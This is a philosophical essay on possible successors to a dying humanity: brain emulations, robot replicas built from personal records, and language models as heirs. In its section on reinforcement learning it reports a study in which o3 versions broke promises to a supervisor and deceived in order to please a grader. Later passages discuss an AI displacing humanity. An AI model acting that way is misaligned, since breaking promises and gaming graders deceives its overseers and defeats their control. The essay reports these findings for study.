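Copying also affects how wrong it is to delete someone. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) proposes an ethic that opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except possibly by their owner. Deleting the last copy of an emulation would then deserve prosecution as murder, while deleting one of several copies would be at worst like damaging property, because somebody could restore it from a backup. Aaronson also explores, with some scepticism, the idea that quantum physics prevents anyone from copying a living brain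 perfectly, in which case every biological person would be the only copy.

One possible objection to emulated heirs is that a society whose members keep backups would seem to have less to lose, since part of what makes the end of humanity so terrible is that each person exists only once. Aaronson adds that a program might pass for human in conversation and still seem "crude and automaton-like" to anyone who could inspect and copy its workings.

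For the society as a whole, however, Aaronson's principle supports the emulations. If some disaster destroyed every copy of every clan, the loss would be final and, under his ethic, as grave as the extinction of a species or the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Backups only make that disaster less likely. Hanson's emulations can archive themselves every five subjective minutes, so people who need the future to last should welcome them as a successor that is hard to wipe out.

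The objection has more force when applied to individuals. A backup preserves someone only up to the moment she made it. If a kilo-em last saved herself eight hours ago in ordinary time, restoring her would erase eleven months of her life, perhaps including a marriage. Frequent archiving would shrink the loss to a few minutes. But Aaronson's test measures what the rest of society loses and, by design, excludes the inner life of the person deleted, who may want to go on living regardless of what has been archived.

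According to McKenzie and colleagues, some supporters of emulation think that any branch immediately becomes a distinct person whose termination is death, while others think that deleting a branch can be acceptable as long as the memories persist. If every branch is a person, most members of Hanson's society die after finishing a short task, and the fact that they don't mind is only partly reassuring.

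### A million mathematicians or a thousand different people

Suppose the last generation in the infertile world has the resources for only one of two projects. It can run a million copies of one mathematician, who all start from the same scan but live among one another and choose their own work. Or it can run one emulation each of a thousand people, including a nurse, a cellist, a farmer and the same mathematician. Every emulation is faithful, can learn and has a life worth living.

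Counting lives favours the million copies over the thousand different people by a thousand to one. Kent's doubts reduce this lead but do not easily remove it. Suppose the first mathematician counts as 1 and each further copy as w, where w = 1 if a copy counts as much as a different person and w = 0 if it counts for nothing. The million copies are then worth 1 + 999,999w, and the thousand different people are worth 1,000. The totals are equal when w = 999/999,999, just under 0.001, so the million copies are worth more even if each further copy counts for only a thousandth of a different person. The value of w might be lower than that on the first morning, when the copies have hardly diverged, but surely not after forty years of separate lives.

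The comparison looks different to people deciding whether their own work still has a point. The million copies of the mathematician would do excellent number theory, but they all learned mathematics from the same teachers, so a mistake that looks right to one may well look right to the rest. They also all remember the same mother and miss the same husband. Some could retrain as nurses or cellists, and with enough time some would be good at it, but they would be starting from books. The thousand different people would already have those skills, along with languages, faiths and feuds that the mathematician never knew. Far more of the living could also find someone they knew among the thousand, or at least someone from their own tradition.

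That makes the thousand better heirs, even if the million lives contain more value. The thousand could also copy themselves later. If each made a thousand copies, there would be about a million of them, and their society would be rather like Hanson's, except that nobody had picked its founders for their productivity.

If the only alternative to the million mathematicians were nobody at all, some living people would have much more reason to welcome them than others. A colleague halfway through a proof could keep working on it, knowing that someone would finish it. A poet whose language the mathematicians couldn't read would have little more reason to write than if only the caregiver robots were left.

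## Lavazza and Vilaça's robot replicas of particular people

The choice between a million mathematicians and a thousand different people assumed that the last generation could scan brains, which is probably decades away. A generation facing extinction sooner would have only what people leave behind, such as letters, recordings and others' memories of them. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) propose humanoid robots that would learn from such material to imitate particular people, and then outlive them.

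### A last resort

Lavazza and Vilaça imagine an extinction slow enough to prepare for. For example, the climate has passed the point of recovery, or one incurable virus follows another, and nobody can move to another planet. A nuclear war would come too quickly, unless people had already built robots and stored them. As people die, robots that copy them take their places and help the last survivors find suitable copies of themselves.

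Alexandre Erler (2024) points out in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* that the effort might do more good if it went into preventing extinction, though he accepts that having no plan in case prevention fails would be irresponsible. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, answer that people can do both, and compare the robots to an insurance policy. After the critic Émile Torres linked the proposal to "digital eugenics", Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, again denied wanting to replace a humanity that could survive.

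The robots are based on Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021). Klara, a robot companion for children, lives with a seriously ill girl named Josie. Josie's mother hires an artist to make a perfect likeness of her daughter, and wants Klara to learn Josie's manner and attitudes well enough to take her place if Josie dies.

Lavazza and Vilaça's robots would pick up everything they could about a person in this way, including her posture, voice, tastes, purposes in life and the people she is fond of. She would also upload many memories as stories, images, sounds and smells, and the system would work out her main character traits from her history. An algorithm would then choose further traits for all the robots to share.

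Lavazza and Vilaça write that even Josie's parents cannot tell Klara from Josie. But in the novel Josie recovers, so nobody tests this. Klara comes to think the imitation would have failed, because what was special about Josie was in the people who loved her.

### Continuity from the outside

Lavazza and Vilaça dismiss uploading from the brain as science fiction and argue that their robots don't need it. They start from the common view that a person continues as long as her memories, character and other mental states are suitably connected over time. They define mental states by what they do. On this view, a fear of dogs is whatever makes someone tense up at barking and cross the road. A robot whose internal states played the same role would have the same fear. If enough of the robot's states matched a particular person's, it would be psychologically continuous with her, whether or not it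 felt anything.

The weak point is inferring the states behind a person's behaviour. Suppose the violin maker stopped going to concerts in her fifties. She may have been going deaf, grieving for someone she used to go with, or bored. A robot that has only watched her will stay at home too. But if somebody offers it a ticket to hear an old friend play, it has to guess whether she would have gone, which depends on why she stopped. She could have told the robot her reason, but people often don't know why they do things, or won't say.

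Her memories would also lose something. Her son may have heard the story of her first violin so often that he tells it better than she did, but he doesn't remember making the violin. A robot given the story, a photograph and the smell of the glue is closer to her son's position than to hers.

How much of a person someone can capture from the outside is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure it.

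### How much an interview captures

In a study first released in 2024, an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. Researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer questions as that person would. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the main result was that the simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

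This does not mean that the simulations got 85% of the answers right. People are inconsistent, so the measure divides the simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

normalised accuracy = (share of answers the simulation gets right) / (share of answers the person repeats two weeks later)

A revised version of the study, Park, Zou and colleagues' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives the raw figures. Participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers. Simulations built from the interviews got 69.4% right, a normalised accuracy of 87%. But always choosing the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual, would get 59.3% right, a normalised accuracy of 75%. The interviews close half the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency. Adding people's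 answers to other survey questions raises raw accuracy to 72.8%, which closes two-thirds of the gap.

That is impressive for two hours of conversation and some questionnaires, but it concerns what people say. The participants also played economic games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to give to somebody else. The interviews and surveys didn't help predict these choices. The average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with only demographic facts such as age and sex, while people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulated players also stayed closer than real people to the choice that earned the most. A replica of the violin maker might therefore state her views on charity perfectly and still give away less money than she would have.

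The simulated people were also more alike than the real ones, and their attitudes matched their politics more closely. Interviews and surveys together removed a little over half of each distortion. The remaining distortion might be tolerable in social science, but if humanity's heirs had it, some unusual combinations of opinion would die out with humanity.

Matching someone's survey answers is much easier than convincing people who knew her. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, distinguishes between passing for human, behaving like a particular person, and being an individual with something of one's own to lose. Brunet thinks a person's style and values are easy to copy, and that a stranger in a short conversation will notice little else. Over the years, a spouse would also notice whether the copy changed in response to events as the original would have. Records of the violin maker's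 past give only limited evidence of how she would have changed, so her replica, like an emulation with the wrong learning rules, could change differently.

An experiment with a replica of the philosopher Daniel Dennett gives some support to the point about strangers. *Digital Replacement of the Dead* (Buben 2025) reports that researchers built the replica from GPT-3, a language model now long out of date. Philosophers, especially experts on Dennett, could tell its answers from his more often than chance, though less often than expected, while other participants did no better than chance.

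Brunet also conjectures that a system that knows it can be reset will not, in the long run, be as cautious and committed as someone who can't undo anything. Lavazza and Vilaça's robots would last indefinitely unless they broke down, but Lavazza and Vilaça also consider giving them a fixed lifespan, which would push the robots to build new ones. A fixed lifespan might make the robots' commitments more like ours, and building new robots would give their society the new generations that Scheffler thinks people need.

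### Filtering out the faults

Lavazza and Vilaça want to leave out parts of the original person deliberately, beyond what a replica will lose by accident. Their robots would either not learn people's antisocial tendencies or learn to inhibit them. All the robots would probably be rational, averse to harming others and inclined to appreciate what humans appreciate. They would live in a society like ours but "cleansed as far as possible of its current flaws". This contradicts Lavazza and Vilaça's claim that each robot would contain the entire human heritage, since the worst parts of that heritage would have been removed.

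Suppose the violin maker had a temper, and once smashed an apprentice's first instrument in front of a customer because the varnish was too thick. A filter for aggression would remove the temper, but it might also remove her high standards, since the two may not have been separate traits in her. If the filter removed only the temper, the robot would still have the uploaded story of the smashed violin, and would seem to remember doing something it couldn't imagine wanting to do. The engineers could delete the story too, but each of these changes would make the robot less like her, even if it also made the robot more pleasant to be around.

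People do change for the better without becoming someone else. A man who stops drinking is still himself, and his friends might say he is more himself than before. But he had his own reasons for stopping, and he remembers what drinking was like. The robot would never have had the temper, so it could not have overcome it.

Giving every robot the same filter would also make the robots more alike. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that a population of kind and submissive Klaras would be ideal, since toughness is sometimes useful, and they suggest that the algorithm could assemble characters who complement one another.

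Filtering does much less damage if the aim is to have heirs rather than copies. Parents, after all, try not to pass on their worst habits. The last generation could drop the claim that each robot continues somebody and try to bring up decent successors instead.

Somebody would still have to decide which traits are faults. Lavazza and Vilaça would leave this decision, and the choice of whom to copy, to an "ultimate algorithm", because they doubt that people of different cultures and religions could agree. The public could vote to adopt the algorithm and leave the details to it. But its makers would have to train it towards general aims such as non-violence, and people who disagree about which traits to keep would probably disagree about the training too.

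In a commentary on the proposal, the philosopher Walter Glannon asks whether robots designed to make the right decisions would lack the "freedom to fall", meaning the freedom to go wrong. Lavazza and Vilaça reply in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024) that the robots would be fallible. They would need some freedom to cope with a changing environment, and nobody could predict how they would use it. In the original proposal, Lavazza and Vilaça accept that competition for energy might make the robots aggressive. If so, the filter would only give them a better start. Lavazza and Vilaça also agree with Glannon that there is no "view from nowhere" to supply a universal standard, which weakens their case for leaving the choice to an algorithm.

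Glannon also asks whether robots with silicon brains would be categorically different from us. Lavazza and Vilaça are unsure, and cite an experiment in which ChatGPT-4's choices in behavioural games and its answers to a personality test closely resembled those of randomly chosen people. In Brunet's terms, this is evidence that a machine can pass for human, but it doesn't show that a machine can be like a particular person or feel anything.

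### A world with nobody to notice

Lavazza and Vilaça think the replicas would probably not be conscious, at least not as we are. They also hold that sentient beings are the main source of value in the universe. It is therefore rather odd that they consider favouring people with the richest inner lives, such as writers and artists, when choosing whom to copy.

Lavazza and Vilaça argue that even unconscious replicas would preserve part of what extinction would destroy. The robots could behave well, as Klara does when she gives up a component she needs because she believes the Sun will help Josie in return. They could also keep adding to knowledge, probably more efficiently than we do. (Lavazza and Vilaça suggest in passing that even a superintelligence that wiped us out would carry on much of what humans have been.) Most importantly, the robots might bring back conscious life, either by developing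 conscious machines or by starting again from simple chemicals and speeding up evolution.

This last argument doesn't depend on the robots' own existence having any value, just as a seed bank is worth building even though nothing grows in it for years. If the robots succeeded, there would again be someone to enjoy the music and benefit from the medicine, and the robots could teach the newcomers what they had learned from us. Lavazza and Vilaça rely on this argument in their reply to Erler. They concede that an AI that blindly carried out orders would not preserve the value of human beings, and say that the successors they propose should aim to create new forms of life that can become conscious. They also suggest hybrid successors containing *brain organoids*, small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory.

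Erler considers whether we could survive as unconscious machines. Psychological continuity, as philosophers such as Derek Parfit define it, requires a chain of connected mental states, but not an unbroken stream of consciousness. If the functional view of mental states is right, a person could live on as what Erler calls an "AI zombie". This survival could even be good for the person, if knowledge, virtue and getting what one wants are good for people even when they feel nothing. But most experts surveyed for Caviola and Saad's *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) doubted that a computer system could have welfare without subjective experience.

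Erler isn't persuaded by these theories either. He thinks few of us would choose extra years of life in a state like sleepwalking, unaware of anything we did, even if we became extraordinary pianists or finished a novel that death would have interrupted. No one, including us, would ever consciously read that novel.

He is probably right, but in the case of the novel neither the writer nor the readers are conscious. If the sleepwalker's novel had conscious readers, some novelists might accept the extra years even though they wouldn't be conscious themselves, just as some would want a friend to finish the manuscript after their death.

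Erler next imagines a world of systems like AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess better than any human. These systems take chess, science, ethics and culture to ever greater heights, but nobody is conscious of any of it. He doubts that this world would contain much value.

Some pursuits would lose more than others in such a world. Medicine would have no patients who could suffer, and nobody would hear the violins. Mathematics would lose less, because an unconscious machine can still prove a theorem. A mathematician who mainly wants to know that a question will be settled might take some comfort from that. If animals survived, robots that looked after them would also be doing something worthwhile. But most of what people hope their successors will carry on is valuable only if somebody experiences it, so unconscious heirs could continue the work without giving the last generation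 much reason to care. Erler concludes that the proposal makes a better case for developing conscious successors.

### Forecasts of conscious machines

Whether anyone could build them is uncertain. In early 2025 Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise about *digital minds*, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. They asked respondents to consider only systems whose capacity for welfare was at least roughly as great as a typical human's. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. The median probabilities rose with time:

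| Created by | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Many respondents who thought digital minds possible argued that the brain produces experience because of how it functions, and that a machine could function in the same way. Sceptics replied that experience might require biology. Respondents often lowered their forecasts because a catastrophe might come first. They would presumably give higher figures for a civilization that survives, but in Lavazza and Vilaça's scenario the catastrophe has already begun.

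These figures are probably too high. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, and they warn that their sample likely contains too many people who find the idea plausible. The median for 2040 was about 50% among digital-minds researchers and among AI research and policy experts, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the seven professional forecasters.

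Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital minds to come from machine learning. Replicas would be machine-learning systems, so the last generation could probably build them sooner than emulations, but would have more reason to doubt that the replicas felt anything.

Asking a replica whether it is conscious would be no more helpful than asking an emulation whether it had survived. Lavazza and Vilaça discuss a test for machine consciousness based partly on how a machine handles ideas such as reincarnation and out-of-body experiences, but they admit that advanced language models could easily pass it. The test would be even less reliable for a replica, because its makers would have designed it to answer as a conscious person would.

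People commit themselves to projects that may fail, so a reasonable chance that the replicas were conscious might be enough to keep some of the last generation working. But those people need their successors to actually be conscious, and merely believing that they are would be like taking Scheffler's drug.

### Replacing the dead

People would be living among replicas of friends and relatives long before the last human died. Buben distinguishes *recollection*, which keeps us aware of what we lost when someone died, from *replacement*, in which we try to cover the loss by giving something else the dead person's role. He worries that interactive replicas encourage replacement. Someone who uses a replica as a replacement treats the dead person as a resource, and may come to see living people as interchangeable too.

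The philosopher Nora Freya Lindemann finds full replacement implausible, because she doesn't think a replica could make her forget that her mother had died. Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler argue that mourners know they are engaging in a kind of make-believe with something that has no life of its own. Buben replies that nobody has to be fooled. The artist Laurie Anderson, for example, writes songs with a chatbot based on her late husband, Lou Reed. She knows that she isn't talking to him and calls three-quarters of its output "completely idiotic and stupid", but it has taken over his role as her collaborator.

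In other cases deception is the purpose. Buben describes a man in China who feared that news of his uncle's death would kill his frail grandmother. The man set out to create an avatar of the uncle that could video-call her. If it worked, she would take comfort in the false belief that her son was alive.

Once everyone had died, no living people would be left to use the replicas in these ways, so this part of Buben's worry would no longer apply. But the difference between replacing someone and succeeding her would still matter. Buben imagines a university using a replica to continue a dead professor's courses, and contrasts this with handing them over to a new colleague. Similarly, a replica of the violin maker might give her customers much of what she gave them, while her apprentice would know that she was gone and carry on her work in his own way. Like an upload, the replica would do little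 to supply the missing generations unless its makers let it become different from her.

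## Language models trained on human writing

The simulated people in the interview study were language models given transcripts of real people's interviews. Someone could also propose a language model as an heir in its own right, without giving it anyone's transcript. It would not be meant to replicate a particular person, so no relative could object that the likeness was wrong. But its descent from human minds is harder to trace than a replica's, because developers train it in stages that use human contributions in different ways.

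### Predicting what people write

A language model is a network containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, a computer feeds it a passage of text, and the network gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The computer then checks which word the author actually used and applies a penalty:

penalty = −log p

where p is the probability that the network gave to that word. A confident correct guess costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a lot. The computer adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, then repeats the process over an enormous quantity of text. Researchers call the product a *base model*.

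A language model learns facts about grammar, grief and varnish because they make text easier to predict, without anyone programming them in. If the violin maker once complained about thick varnish on a web forum, her post changed the model's numbers very slightly, and so did the replies from people who like thick varnish. Her influence on the model was small and mixed with that of many other writers.

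A base model can continue one person's complaint in her tone and other people's replies in theirs. It has inherited an enormous range of characters but has none of its own. Like a model trained on a diary, it inherits only what people recorded. An apprentice who works beside a craftswoman for ten years learns a lot by watching her hands, and almost none of that is ever written down.

### Centaur and its critics

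In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tested how closely such a model can follow human behaviour. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. The researchers further trained Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, on people's choices in psychology experiments. The training data covered 160 experiments, about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices, all written out as text. A typical transcript gives the instructions, then what the participant saw, which key she pressed and what she won in each round. The researchers trained the model to predict only the key presses, and tested it on the tenth of participants they had held back.

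Centaur's average penalty was 0.44, which corresponds to giving the participant's actual choice a typical probability of about 64%. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (about 56%), and models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments scored 0.56 (about 57%).

Llama scored close to the specialised models without any training on these transcripts. It could see each participant's earlier choices, which helps a good deal, but ordinary text also seems to contain a lot of information about how people choose. Centaur still outperformed Llama when the researchers changed a game's story from spaceships to magic carpets, added a third option to a two-way choice, or moved to logic problems, which were not in the training data.

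Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was exploiting statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices. They altered the text of four tasks on which it did especially well. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always output the letter J, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When they left only the participant's choices, it beat them on two. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that these results shift the burden of proof but don't refute the wider programme, since Centaur still did best with the original text.

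The instruction to output J is a weaker test than it looks. Researchers trained Centaur to predict what participants do, and the people in the altered transcripts were plainly pressing other keys too, so anyone trying to predict their next key press would ignore the instruction.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a more telling test on fourteen smaller models they had trained on the same data. They blanked out what participants saw and the results participants got, but kept the layout and the choices. The models lost 75.7% of what they had learned and did worse than chance, so they must have been using the content of the experiments. The models were much less reliable on unfamiliar experiments, where only three of the fourteen beat the best model not trained on human choices.

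Predicting a person is also easier than behaving like one without her choices to copy. Suppose a player repeatedly chooses between two options. One pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after fifty rounds. A program that always guesses she will repeat her last choice will predict most of her moves, because after each switch it bases its next guess on her new choice. If the program plays by itself, it will pick the same option forever, even after the odds swap.

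Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur play this game by itself. It adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. The ordinary Llama model did better. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's play was human-like when it ran by itself in a different game, about when to explore and when to settle. When Namazova and colleagues tried that game, Centaur's play differed substantially from people's.

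An heir would be in the same position as the program playing by itself, because once humanity was gone, there would be no human choices to correct it.

Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes Centaur as a move towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether similar behaviour implies similar mental processes. This is a serious objection to a theory of the mind, but psychological descent doesn't require similar mental processes. When the apprentice taps a piece of spruce, he may be listening for something quite different from what the violin maker heard, but he still got the habit from her. However, a habit that works by a different mechanism may fail in new conditions, as Centaur's did when the odds changed.

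### A character that nobody had

A base model is awkward to use. It may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations in which an assistant gives helpful answers. They also collect judgments about which of several replies is best, and adjust the model to favor the preferred kind. Both steps are part of *post-training*, and they leave the model answering almost everyone in the same patient, courteous way.

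This character's traits are human, since the base model had already learned from text how a patient teacher or a tactful doctor talks. But no teacher or doctor ever had this exact combination of traits. The model's developers selected the combination, much as Lavazza and Vilaça's algorithm would select traits for their robots.

Post-training also makes models somewhat worse at predicting people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on a larger collection of experiments, with 208,021 participants. Models trained to follow instructions had an average loss of 0.11, measured as an effect size, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small. In the Qwen family, the loss grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, even though the base models were getting better at predicting people. This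 need not be inevitable, because extra training on human choices improved Centaur's predictions on unfamiliar tasks by 0.28.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a larger difference in games where people bargain or decide whether to trust each other over several rounds. They compared 120 base models with post-trained models from the same developers on 10,050 human decisions. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-off games and simple lotteries, the post-trained models usually predicted better. They suggest that post-training teaches a model to expect the behaviour people approve of. That expectation is accurate enough for a single decision, but less so over several rounds, when people bluff, bear grudges and retaliate.

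These results concern prediction, and a model can predict behavior without sharing it. Still, they suggest that post-training passes on people's standards better than their conduct. Many parents would accept that in their children. But an heir that couldn't see why someone would turn down a good offer out of spite would struggle to understand a fair number of our novels.

A model might recover some of the lost variety by playing different human characters. Binz and colleagues tested this in their 2026 study by giving models facts about each participant, such as age, gender, nationality and education, in the form of an interview. The effect on their predictions of that person's choices was between −0.02 and 0.02, which is almost nothing. Shapira and colleagues instructed models to play someone naive, selfish or emotional, and the base models still won more than nine comparisons in ten. In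 the work on replicas, however, two-hour interviews did improve predictions of individuals' survey answers, so a model probably needs much more than basic demographic facts to play a character accurately.

### Rewarding results

The training described so far uses human writing and human judgments as targets. *Reinforcement learning* can do without both. In a common version, the model makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic grader checks the results (for example, by running a program the model has written), and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The score is the same whether the model solved the problem as a person would have or in a way nobody has tried.

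People still choose the problems and build the grader, and the model starts from what it learned by predicting text. But a method it finds by trial and error may have no human source. In 2026, Binz and colleagues compared kinds of post-training and found that training models to reason step by step towards correct answers reduced their likeness to people the most, by 0.14. Part of the reason may be that this training replaces human biases and rules of thumb with better reasoning, which few people would consider grounds for rejecting an heir.

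A change in a model's goals is a bigger worry. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in one long run of reinforcement learning, do what their developers want or what they believe the grader will reward. These usually coincide, so the researchers made them conflict. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts to teach it that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.

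Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool during a programming task that it could finish only by using that tool. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version could therefore keep its word, but whether it did depended heavily on what it predicted the grader would reward. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern, as did harmless style choices such as single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the model increasingly favoured the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and even an invented European law. Its behaviour changed comparatively little in conflicts between two of the others.

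Højmark and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can strengthen a motive that developers never intended to pass on. They studied a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the versions they tested had received no safety training, so the results don't show how often the public version of o3 would break a promise.

Writing what the examiner wants to read is a human habit, and the late version did get its idea of an examiner from us, along with its idea of a promise. But students who write for the examiner usually care about other things too, and they eventually leave school. Højmark and colleagues point out that when no grader is present, such a model's behaviour is no longer tied to what its developers want. After the last human died, there might be nobody left to give marks. If a machine had been making violins to earn marks, the last generation would have little reason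 to expect it to keep making them, or to make them well.

### A library or an heir

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) see a large model mainly as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. They think it is wrong to see a language model as a new kind of person, though a chatbot's sociable manner makes that easy to do. They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* adds libraries and languages to the comparison and calls it a category error to see the models as self-motivated agents in the making.

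A medium of this kind can matter greatly to the collective afterlife without being an heir. A library might preserve the violin maker's notes for a reader two centuries from now, but it won't finish the cello. Someone has to take up the work. In the infertile world, a language model that only responded to questions would be like a library with no visitors. It would be worth leaving behind if emulations or other successors were coming, since they could learn from it what they had missed, but it wouldn't supply those successors.

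The comparison fits a base model very well, but it fits less well once developers have trained a model to act. Unlike a library, the o3 versions in the promise experiment wrote code, used tools and made promises to a supervisor that they could break. Something can be both a medium and an agent, as the apprentice is when he passes on what the violin maker taught him and also decides which commissions to take. On this second reading, language models carry human concepts and values forward in much the same way, by using them.

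There is a strong case that language models learn human concepts from text. A model that has learned to predict human writing can work with the ideas of a debt, a joke or a half-finished proof, and can apply them to cases that no writer described. The evidence that models also learn human values is more mixed. In one exchange, which Højmark and colleagues chose as a vivid example, the late version of o3 recalls that OpenAI's leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasons that the grader will probably reward a finished task, makes a promise and breaks it. It even describes this as deception in its reasoning, so it understood the concept of honesty but did not act on it.

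Base models have the closest connection to human writing, but they have no steady aims and are the least like agents. Reinforcement learning makes models better at pursuing goals over many steps, and it can do so without human examples. So the training that makes a model a possible heir may also weaken its connection to human writing. A good outcome is still possible, since developers could reward models for keeping promises as well as for finishing tasks, but they would need a way to tell whether a model cared about the promise or only about the reward.

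An heir would also have to decide for itself what was worth doing. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August et al., 2026) studied this with a game about brewing potions. The player chooses which of six potions to attempt and works out the recipe by trial and error. Some recipes contain clues to others. The 175 human participants gradually explored, though they were not paid extra for learning more recipes, and their approaches varied. Centaur and four general-purpose models played fifty times each. Most either found one potion that worked and kept making it, or did surprisingly badly, and runs of the same model were much alike. Telling two of the models that they were university students in an experiment helped only a little.

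The four general-purpose models in the main comparison are more than a year old, though the researchers reached the same conclusions with the newer GPT-5.4, which played the original game on a screen. Later models may explore more. If they don't, a world of such heirs would resemble the million copies of one mathematician, and the heirs might also all keep repeating the same work.

### A successor that displaced us

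Lavazza and Vilaça remark that even an AI that wiped us out would carry on much of what humans have been, which extends the second reading to the worst case. They are answering the objection that a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, might destroy humanity before their robot replicas were ready. They call this AI a "super-successor" because humans would have created and educated it, though they don't know whether it would be the successor we would like. They compare it to Cain, who murdered his brother and went on to have descendants, some good and some bad.

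In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler finds this conceivable but unlikely. In the usual story, a hostile superintelligence is an extremely powerful system, typically not conscious, that pursues a goal people gave it in a way they never foresaw. His example is an AI that gives everyone cancer to find a cure as fast as possible. People would have designed such a system purely as a tool, so he sees little reason to expect it to have the qualities that Lavazza and Vilaça want in a successor.

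Language models complicate Erler's picture because they begin with human writing rather than a single goal. If a descendant of today's models displaced us, it would know the story of Cain and most of what anyone has written about it, so Lavazza and Vilaça are probably right about what such an AI would contain. But the late version of o3 also contained the idea of a promise. An AI that understood every human value but acted only to raise a score would be much closer to Erler's cancer researcher than to Cain, who at least grew up with human feelings.

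Displacement would also damage the inheritance, whatever the AI contains. Suppose a burglar kills the violin maker, finds her half-finished cello and completes it beautifully from her notes. Her work continues and her methods survive, but she handed nothing over, and knowing that he would finish the cello would not have encouraged her to keep carving. The AI would be like a newcomer at Scheffler's party who had murdered the other guests, so a personalized relation to the future would be even harder to find.

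The comparison with Cain works better over a long period. Many people alive today descend from conquerors, and nobody thinks this disqualifies them from inheriting the cultures their ancestors attacked. If a hostile AI eventually produced conscious beings who read our books and worked on the problems we left unsolved, it would be harsh to reject them for what their maker did. But the last generation would have no particular reason to expect such beings, since an AI could learn everything about us without wanting to make anyone like us.

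Lavazza and Vilaça also mention that a superintelligence might destroy humanity by accident and leave enough computing power for other artificial successors. Erler doubts that anyone should rely on this. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that almost any superintelligence would seek more computing power, whatever its final goal, which would give it a motive to take the replicas' share. People could try to protect the replicas with a friendly AI strong enough to hold off the hostile one, but Erler points out that such an AI should also have been able to save the people.

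## Danaher's proposal to create artificial offspring

Danaher argues that we should deliberately create artificial successors because doing so could make our own lives more meaningful. His 2018 paper remains the fullest argument that artificial minds could provide the collective afterlife Scheffler thinks we need, although Danaher calls it "an extended thought experiment".

### Data and Lal

Danaher introduces the idea with an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. Data, an android who serves as an officer on a starship, builds himself a child called Lal. When he finds her kissing a senior colleague, he asks the man what his intentions are. Lal later dies when her brain fails, and Data copies her memories into his own mind so that part of her can go on. The episode makes Data sympathetic by showing how human he is in wanting a child. Danaher thinks we should want to be more like Data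 and have artificial children too.

Danaher uses "artificial" to mean made by human skill, from raw materials, to some sort of plan. Things that our creations make also count, so Lal qualifies even though an android built her. He sets aside children conceived by IVF and genetically engineered children as borderline cases. "Offspring" need not be childlike or have a special bond with a parent, and they could come into the world as adults. But they must perceive the world much as we do, care about similar things, and be less prone to illness and decay. Data is a good model only with the emotion chip he acquires later, since Danaher suspects that sharing our values may require emotions.

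### The argument in five steps

Danaher's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The lives of those who exist after us are an important source of meaning in our own lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that make us more likely to keep what gives our lives meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Creating artificial offspring is more likely to secure a collective afterlife that sustains meaning than having biological offspring is.
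5. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

Danaher's conclusion is modest, since other reasons might outweigh the one he gives. He cares what happens to artificial offspring, but his case for creating them rests on how the prospect of them benefits people alive now.

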